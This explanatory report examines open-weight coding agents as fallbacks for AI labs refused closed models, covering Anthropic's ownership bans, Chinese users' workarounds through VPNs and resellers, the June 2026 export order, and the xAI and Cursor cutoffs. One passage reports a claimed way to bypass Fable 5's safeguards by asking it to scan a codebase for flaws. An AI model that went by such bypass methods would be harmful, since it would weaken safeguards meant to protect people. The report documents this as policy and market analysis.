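# Open-weight coding agents as a fallback for AI labs cut off from closed frontier tools

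## What a lab loses when it is refused a coding agent, and what it can run instead

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. AI labs, the companies and research groups that train AI models, now use these agents for much of their own programming. The strongest agents run on closed frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time and are available only through their owners' services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own most of these models, and an owner can cut off a customer.

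A lab refused a closed coding agent can turn to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. If every closed supplier refuses the lab, such a model is its fallback, meaning the best tool it can still use. The best-known open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The makers may stop publishing new models, but they cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Since early 2025, the research group Epoch AI has tracked how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and it collects its work on the subject under *Open-weight models*.

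### What the agents do all day

Training a model involves a lot of ordinary engineering. Engineers have to write the code that feeds data to thousands of chips, start the runs, work out why some crash and measure the results. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, 55% used its model Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features. They mostly did high-level design themselves.

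Within a year, coding agents were taking on larger tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster and some text about the problem. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

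Agents also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended trial, a group of agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

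That division of labour is typical. In about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, which it analysed for Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the company found that people made most decisions about what to do and Claude most decisions about how. So a lab that loses its agent loses mainly execution. It keeps its ideas, and gets through fewer of them. (Anthropic sells the agent in question, and nearly all the detailed evidence about work inside labs is of this kind.)

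### Grounds for refusal

A vendor can cut off a lab under an ordinary contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibits customers from using the service to build a competing product, expressly including training competing AI models. That covers much of the core business of a lab that trains general-purpose models. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking this rule. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice.

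A lab can also be refused because of who owns it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's regional ban to any firm more than half owned by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic's reasons included distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. A government can also force a supplier to withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for all customers.

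A lab may therefore have thirty days to prepare, or an evening.

### Weights, a cluster and a harness

To replace the agent, a lab needs a copy of the weights, computers that can hold them, and software that turns a model into an agent.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its design, known as a mixture of experts, divides most of the network into blocks and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different blocks, so the machine has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores these blocks at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The whole model would take about 800 GB at that rate, but the remaining parts use eight bits and add somewhat more. The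 serving instructions in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* give a download size of about 865 GB and a download time of one and a half to three hours. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a larger size, about 960 GB.

vLLM is a free program that loads a model onto GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and answers requests. Its recipe fits V4-Pro on a single server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs. Space is tight enough that vLLM caps the context, the text the model can take into account at once, at 800,000 tokens instead of the full million. The rest of the memory goes to a cache of what the model has already read. Agents fill this cache fast, since every file they open and every command result stays in the context. DeepSeek designed V4-Pro with this in mind: at a million tokens its cache takes a tenth of the memory that the company's previous model needed.

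Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is bigger. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The easiest setup in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) is a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355Xs. A lab with older hardware needs more GPUs. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide for a rival serving program, specifies four servers of eight H100s each. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, tried that setup on 28 July, using 32 H100s at $64 an hour in total. The download was 1,561 GB, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At that price, a year of continuous running costs about $560,000.

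This is roughly the least hardware that will load the model. It is a poor guide to how many engineers the machines can serve, each perhaps running several agents at once. Spheron, another GPU rental company, quotes Moonshot as recommending 64 or more accelerators. A large lab would need several copies of the model, and it could not run experiments on the GPUs that serve its agents.

Some of the labs that closed suppliers refuse also have trouble buying American chips, but they can run some open-weight models on Huawei's Ascend hardware. SGLang lists Ascend configurations for Kimi K3, and a compressed V4-Pro runs on two or four Huawei servers, depending on the server generation, according to vLLM's Ascend guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

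Instead of running the open-weight model on its own cluster, a lab can pay a hosting company to run it. The host might also refuse service, but a lab can replace a host far more easily than it can replace the sole owner of a closed model. Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues caution in *how far behind are open models* that bugs at third-party hosts can slightly degrade a model's performance and are hard to detect.

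The last component is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands. The choice of harness can make a very large difference to how well a model performs. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected public leaderboard results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The researchers work for Tessl, an agent-tooling company with an interest in the conclusion, but they did not produce the scores.

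A refused lab has to use a weaker model, but limited results for Kimi K3 suggest that running it outside Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, does not make performance much worse. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a minimal harness. On Moonshot's in-house test, it did slightly better in Claude Code than in Kimi Code. The choice of harness still needs some care, because Moonshot trained K3 to see its complete earlier reasoning and tool calls at each step. A harness that drops them gives the model a kind of history it wasn't trained on.

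### Measuring the distance in months

People usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, which can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how many months ago the best closed model was as capable as today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how many months open-weight models will need to match today's best closed model.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, matched it on several tests when it came out on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. This lag can be measured backward from January or forward from September, but nobody could have known the forward-looking lag in September. Ihle and colleagues therefore measure backward. For a given benchmark score, they calculate the time from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open model does, and assign that lag to the open model's release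 date.

The method's average can overstate how far behind a new open model is on the day it appears. A model that makes a big jump can cross several scores at once, including some that closed models passed long before, and those older scores add longer gaps to the average.

The backward-looking lag measures how dated a refused lab's tools have just become, and the forward-looking lag measures how long the lab must wait for a fallback as good as the agent it lost. By then, the closed frontier will have moved again. Estimates of the backward-looking lag in 2026 range from an average of four months, on Epoch AI's general capability index, to the eight to ten months that Ihle and colleagues found on private tests.

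A month of progress can mean a lot or a little, so it helps to translate months into time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the standard measurement. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person twelve hours, however long the model itself takes. Anthropic summarises the trend as a rise from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, with a recent doubling time of roughly four months.

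If the horizon doubles every *D* months and the fallback is *L* months behind, the fallback's horizon is 2^(−*L*/*D*) times that of the closed frontier. If *D* is four, a four-month lag halves the length of task that a lab can delegate with a 50% chance of success, and an eight-month lag cuts it to a quarter. The formula assumes that a lag measured on other benchmarks also holds for long tasks, an empirical assumption that could easily be wrong.

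### How a standard test wore out

Any estimate of how far open-weight agents lag behind closed ones is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was long the standard test for coding agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a change. Hidden tests then grade the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others passed before and must still pass. OpenAI selected the 500 problems by having software engineers review 1,699 from an earlier version, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and discard the unfair ones.

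The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know why the remaining problems were unsolved. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In one case, the hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, which left the leaders almost no room to pull ahead.

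The other trouble was that models had memorized some of the problems, which come from public projects whose fixes are also public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

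All three models that OpenAI questioned were closed, so its audit does not show that open-weight models gained more from leaked answers. The bigger problem for comparisons is that top scores are already close to the benchmark's ceiling. In April 2026 DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4-Pro, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but a near-tie so close to the ceiling is weak evidence that two agents are equally useful. Held-out benchmarks address the leaks by keeping their tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but they can also have faulty tests.

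### From months to research speed

A lab ultimately cares about its research speed-up, which is how many times faster its research moves with AI tools than without them. This is much smaller than the figures usually quoted. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was about four times as much output as without AI. But Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast, according to the account of its August risk report in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Research speeds up less than coding partly because faster coding does not shorten a three-week training run or add chips to the cluster.

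If *s* is the speed-up over working without AI that a lab gets from closed frontier tools, and *f* is the speed-up it gets from the fallback, then switching to the fallback loses it a fraction 1 − *f*/*s* of its research speed. With invented values of 1.8 for *s* and 1.5 for *f*, the loss is 17%. If *s* is below two, even a lab that lost every AI tool would keep more than half its speed, and a useful fallback should let it keep more. Benchmarks measure the fallback's lag in months rather than *f*, and it is difficult to work out how much research speed a lag of four or ten months takes away.

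## Access refused by nationality: Chinese-owned companies from 2025, and all foreigners in June 2026

Claude has never been officially available in mainland China. Anthropic opened its public website in July 2023 to users in the United States and Britain, and it left China out of every later expansion. Chinese companies bought access anyway, some through subsidiaries abroad, and in September 2025 Anthropic changed its rules to stop them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models.

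### A test of ownership

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced a rule barring any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a place that Anthropic doesn't serve. Direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% is only one example of such control, so a company controlled by a Chinese shareholder with a 40% stake could also be barred. The rule doesn't depend on the nationality of a company's staff, so a Chinese citizen at an American-owned lab kept access.

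Anthropic gave security and competition as its reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who run them would prefer, and a subsidiary abroad might use Claude to build applications that end up serving the military. Such companies could also use Claude to advance their own AI development, for instance by distillation, and then compete with American firms. So Anthropic was partly worried about the effect at issue here, that access to its models speeds up a rival lab.

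In 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Companies based in China already could not use its commercial services, as AFP noted in a story that Dawn published as *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised. Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

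### Enforcement and evasion

A vendor can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who its customers are. Anthropic eventually began asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a phone or webcam photo. The Information reported that a co-founder of a Beijing AI start-up lost access to Claude Code in the week after the announcement, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason. By the weekend he was using Codex from OpenAI, which also bars customers in China but did not ask for ID.

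Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans. Users appealed about 398,000 of these closures and won about 42,000 of the appeals, or about 11%. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of roughly $33 billion, came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms. These figures cover violations of every kind from every country, so they don't measure Chinese demand. 袁 thinks Chinese users supplied a considerable part of the money, which is plausible, but the filing's totals don't establish it.

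On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff at two of China's largest technology companies had kept using Claude. Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. The engineers used these over virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country, according to The Free Press Journal. Other companies got access through cloud providers. Investing.com and The Free Press Journal were repeating the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the matter, so these details all come from a single report.

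Anthropic can stop corporate accounts in Singapore more easily than engineers' personal accounts, because it can look up the corporate owner. An engineer who pays with a personal card and claims the money back looks like any other private customer, so the ownership rule is almost useless unless Anthropic can work out where the engineer is or who employs them.

People without an employer's help can buy from resellers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) describes a trade in accounts on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, and a newer business in "transfer stations". A transfer station buys access to Anthropic's programming interface outside China, relays customers' requests through it, and charges by usage. This gives start-ups and other professional users a steadier connection than an account that might be closed. Enforcement does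 not seem to have shrunk the business, which IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) still described as expanding rapidly in October 2026.

### Why engineers with free open models wanted Claude

The best evidence from inside Chinese labs comes from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models. He visited Moonshot, Z.ai, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and others in spring 2026, and described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. All of the researchers he met mentioned building with Claude, and some also mentioned their own companies' tools, such as the command-line agents for Kimi and GLM. Engineers at several technology companies, as well as academics, told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code.

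These people could run the strongest open-weight models for the price of the computing, and those at Moonshot and Z.ai were building such models themselves. They still went to some trouble to use a product whose owner was trying to block them, probably because they found it better in their daily work. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has studied the resale market, told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that in coding "you can obviously tell the gap".

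If that lag holds for long coding tasks and time horizons double every four months, an open-weight agent could handle tasks about a fifth to a third as long as those the best closed agent could handle at the same 50% success rate. But Qian was citing other people's analysis in an interview, and Lambert mentioned in passing a wider range of three to nine months for the lag.

Engineers also choose Claude for reasons that have little to do with the model's capability, including price. Resold access can cost as little as 10% of the official rate, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, and a ByteDance engineer whose employer refunded the subscription paid nothing. At those prices, even a slight advantage over other tools would be enough reason to choose Claude. Habit probably matters too, because an engineer who has spent months learning to instruct Claude Code, and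 whose colleagues all use it, would lose time by switching even to an equally good tool.

Lambert noticed something that points towards habit or product quality. Surprisingly few of the researchers mentioned Codex, although it was surging in popularity around San Francisco. Codex also runs on closed frontier models, and OpenAI's products were easier to reach from China. If engineers had simply wanted the most capable model they could get, one would expect more of them to have talked about it. Qian did say that Chinese developers overwhelmingly prefer both Claude Code and Codex to domestic tools, so the two accounts do not fit together perfectly. Lambert's conversations were also informal, and people mentioning a tool to a visitor is some way from a record of what they use. (One commenter, who claimed to work at a lab on his itinerary, thought the researchers had hidden the rivalry between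 labs from him because he was a visitor.)

People who build models also have a reason to use the leading competing model, because they want to know what it can do. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of going further and distilling it.

A preference for Claude is decent evidence that *s*, the speed-up from closed tools, is larger than *f*, the speed-up from the fallback. It is very weak evidence of the ratio between them, which determines the loss, because someone choosing between two agents picks the better one whether it saves ten minutes a day or three hours.

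The evasion also makes Chinese labs' progress weak evidence of how well a lab can do without Claude. Anthropic's ownership rule has applied to these labs since September 2025, and they have gone on releasing strong models. But if their researchers were building with Claude all along, the labs had unreliable access to a closed agent rather than no access. A lab that really had to depend on open-weight agents might have moved more slowly. The Beijing co-founder's experience has the same limitation, because he replaced one closed tool with another.

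### Alibaba bans Claude Code

Alibaba came closer to a real test, by its own choice. In March 2026 it was planning to give employees free use of its in-house AI tools, including its coding platform Qoder, and to refund those who bought outside development tools, according to *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan to provide employees* (2026), a short news item. By July it was banning the best-known of those outside tools.

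The reason was code that developers had found inside Claude Code at the end of June. It inspected the user's environment, including the time zone and information about proxies (servers that relay a connection and can hide where it starts), and added subtle markers to the prompts sent to Anthropic's servers. An Anthropic employee confirmed on 30 June that this was an experiment from March, meant to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to a Reuters story republished as AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). The employee, Thariq Shihipar, added that stronger safeguards had since replaced the experiment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

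Employers have good reason to worry about undisclosed code in a tool that runs on their developers' machines. Alibaba put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and banned its use from 10 July, an insider confirmed to Caixin (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Yicai's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*, citing its own source, reported that the company recommended Qoder as the replacement. The Information reported that staff also had to delete all Claude models.

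Alibaba makes the Qwen models, so few companies are better placed to fall back on open weights. Its managers evidently thought they could manage without Claude Code. But they were also motivated by the security risk and by a quarrel with Anthropic, which had accused Alibaba of distillation weeks earlier, so their decision is weak evidence that the loss was small. Qoder is a platform, not a model, so the instruction to use it doesn't show which models Alibaba's engineers ended up with. Comparing how much working code the same teams finished before and after 10 July would be far more informative, but the news coverage includes no such comparison.

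### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government's order restricted access by each user's citizenship, whereas Anthropic's rule was based on who owns a company. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday.

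It was an "is informed" letter. American export rules allow the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first writing a general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which provides for such letters, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

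The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A German engineer therefore needed a licence whether in San Francisco or Berlin, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

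It is unsettled whether the law reaches this far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, since the model itself stays where it is. Members of Congress also questioned the department about the order in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to. A single department can therefore send a letter that cuts a lab off from the closed model it depends on.

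Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

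Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, even though the order would have let American citizens keep using them. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Checking the account holder would not have been enough, because many companies build Claude into internal tools and automated workflows, where one account may carry requests from a whole office.

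### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The two models that became unavailable were very new. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June, only days before the order. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had gone to a more limited group. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as did GPT-5.5. A lab that lost Fable 5 on Friday could immediately go back to whatever it had been using in May.

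The immediate fallback was thus another closed model, and users lost at most Fable 5's improvement over its predecessors. Few teams could have reorganised their work around Fable 5 in a few days. The episode shows how suddenly access can end, but almost nothing about how a lab would fare with DeepSeek or GLM. Users of Mythos 5 may have fared worse, since models with full safeguards might refuse some of their security work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

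The order also covered some of Anthropic's own researchers. If their American colleagues kept using the new models internally, the company had two groups of researchers with different tools for more than two weeks. Comparing their output would give at least a rough estimate of how much one model generation helps researchers. However, Anthropic did not say in its statement whether the Americans kept access, and even a clean comparison would be between two closed models, not between a closed model and an open-weight one.

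Makers of open-weight models saw an opportunity. Z.ai, whose listed company is called Knowledge Atlas, released GLM-5.2 and posted that "we choose to believe in a different path" at a time when frontier models could suddenly become unavailable. Its shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026). The rise is hard to interpret because investors were reacting to both the new model and the news about Anthropic, and in any case it reflects their expectations about future customers.

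There appear to be no published usage figures linking those weeks to a shift towards open-weight models. A small shift would not be surprising, since Opus 4.8 was still available and required no new hardware. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to keep internal records of when they lost access and which substitute model, if any, they deployed. Those records may show whether anyone chose an open model when a slightly older closed one was available.

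Having a second closed supplier did not fully protect labs either. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Labs could still use GPT-5.5, but the government had now restricted the newest models of two competing companies. An open-weight copy on a lab's own servers would have kept running despite the restrictions on either company.

The government relaxed its order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after a nineteen-day absence. The risk-analysis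 firm RANE (2026) noted Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, so labs that had waited for Fable 5 still had the older model doing part of their programming.

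## Access refused to competitors: xAI and Cursor

An American lab with American owners can also lose access if its supplier regards it as a competitor. Anthropic set the precedent with Windsurf, an AI code editor that offered Claude to its users. In June 2025, while OpenAI was moving to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of the editor's Claude capacity with less than a week's notice, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", a remark repeated in *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini and let users connect their own Claude accounts. Some weeks later, it could again offer Claude directly to paying customers. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, which had reportedly been using Claude to benchmark its own models.

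Both companies had another closed model to turn to, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, probably did too when Anthropic cut it off in January 2026.

### "A hit on productivity"

Engineers at xAI had been using Claude through Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In January, Claude stopped responding. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff he had heard from Cursor that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". The journalist Kylie Robison published his message, and VentureBeat traced the policy to the clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbids using Claude to build a competing product.

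Wu called this both bad and good news, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. xAI would take "a hit on productivity", but the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models".

Wu's statement is one of the most direct from anyone at an AI lab about losing a closed agent, but it was a forecast made within days of the cutoff, and he didn't quantify it. He left xAI about a month later. Nobody has published a comparison of, for example, how much code xAI's engineers merged or how many experiments they ran in the months before and after the cutoff.

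It is also unclear what the engineers used next. Wu mentioned only Anthropic's models, so they could presumably still choose OpenAI's in the same editor, and they had xAI's own Grok. OpenAI's models may have been a good substitute. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. GPT-5.2 scored 56.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest coding model at the time of the cut, scored 48.4. xAI's staff evidently had reasons to prefer Claude, but if they moved to GPT-5.2, the hit that Wu expected came from swapping one closed model for another, and falling back on an open-weight model might have set them back further.

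### Seven months to a comparable model

xAI's efforts to build a replacement went badly at first. Musk made coding one of xAI's four divisions on 11 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). By mid-March the company had scrapped two versions of its coding tool and hired two Cursor executives to run the product line, according to *xAI Recruits Two Cursor Executives After Scrapping Its Coding Tool* (2026), a digest of reporting by Ars Technica. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* that people inside xAI were frustrated that its models did so much worse at coding than Claude Code and Codex.

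In April, xAI and Cursor announced a technical partnership, and Musk's company obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Grok 4.5 followed in July. xAI developed it for coding and agent work and trained it jointly with Cursor, according to 程's *马斯克奇袭Claude！速度翻倍，价格腰斩，杀进AI编程牌桌* (2026).

In August its successor, Grok 4.6, tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agent tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both scored 59, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Grok 4.6 also came first on CursorBench, with 70.8% against 70.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5. That result deserves less weight because the margins are tiny and Musk publicised it a week after SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, took ownership of the benchmark's maker.

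Musk's own ratings were more modest. In September he put Grok 4.7 roughly level with Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Grok 4.6 had already tied with Opus 5 on the agent index, so either the newer model was little better or the index had overrated the older one. On 10 November Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, though he expected Grok 5 might overtake it within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Musk usually has every reason to promote his models, so the admission is fairly credible.

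Ten months after the cutoff, xAI had its own coding model, somewhat behind Anthropic's best. This is weak evidence of how much the cutoff slowed the lab.

### Departures, a merger and an acquisition

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, within a month of the cut. Wu and another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, left about a week later. By then half of the twelve founders had gone, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). The last of Musk's co-founders left before the end of March (The Next Web, 2026). Musk meanwhile brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the lab, and they dismissed employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (The Sun Daily, 2026).

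Any of this could slow even a lab whose engineers had the best tools available. The loss of Claude probably explains little of the upheaval. Founders had been leaving since mid-2024, and Nolan reported tension over the pace of product development. Weak coding models were probably also one reason xAI's engineers were using Claude. The cut may have made the coding division's troubles worse, but the failures of February and March don't show how much Claude had helped.

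From April, xAI also benefited from Cursor's training methods, its data and eventually its staff. Wayt, Bratton and Woo report in *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount* that Cursor staff were visiting xAI's offices within weeks of the option deal. Grok's improvement by August mostly shows what a very rich company can achieve by arranging to buy a leading maker of coding agents, so it is weak evidence that losing Claude did little harm.

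xAI had also learned from a closed competitor. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that the lab had distilled OpenAI's models, a point that OpenAI later used against it. A lab with no access to closed models, past or present, could not have done the same.

xAI could still get a rough estimate from its own records. Some of its teams must have used Claude heavily before January and others hardly at all. If the output of the heavy users fell relative to the others' after the cut, the difference would give some idea of the loss, since the merger affected both groups. The departures would need separate treatment, because they may have hit some teams harder than others.

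### How Cursor turned Kimi into Composer

Cursor depended on closed models for the product it sold. On 5 January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an emergency meeting and told employees that the company needed to build its own model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings and build its own AI*. Cursor relied heavily on Claude while Anthropic was selling a rival product, Claude Code. By February, Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's. Employees had also been worried since Anthropic cut off Windsurf. (These details come from anonymous employees, by way of an article that reworks another outlet's reporting.)

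Cursor released Composer 2 in March. It succeeded Composer 1 and 1.5, so the company was already training coding models and did not do all the work in ten weeks. After outsiders reported that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also says it started from K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Its researchers chose the model after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's internal code.

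They then trained it further in two stages. In the first, called continued pretraining, the model kept learning to predict the next token, now on a large body of text that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended them to 256,000, and a brief final phase trained the model on selected coding tasks. To test the value of this stage, Cursor gave copies of a smaller open-weight model from Qwen three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same second stage. The copies that predicted code better after the first stage earned higher rewards in the second.

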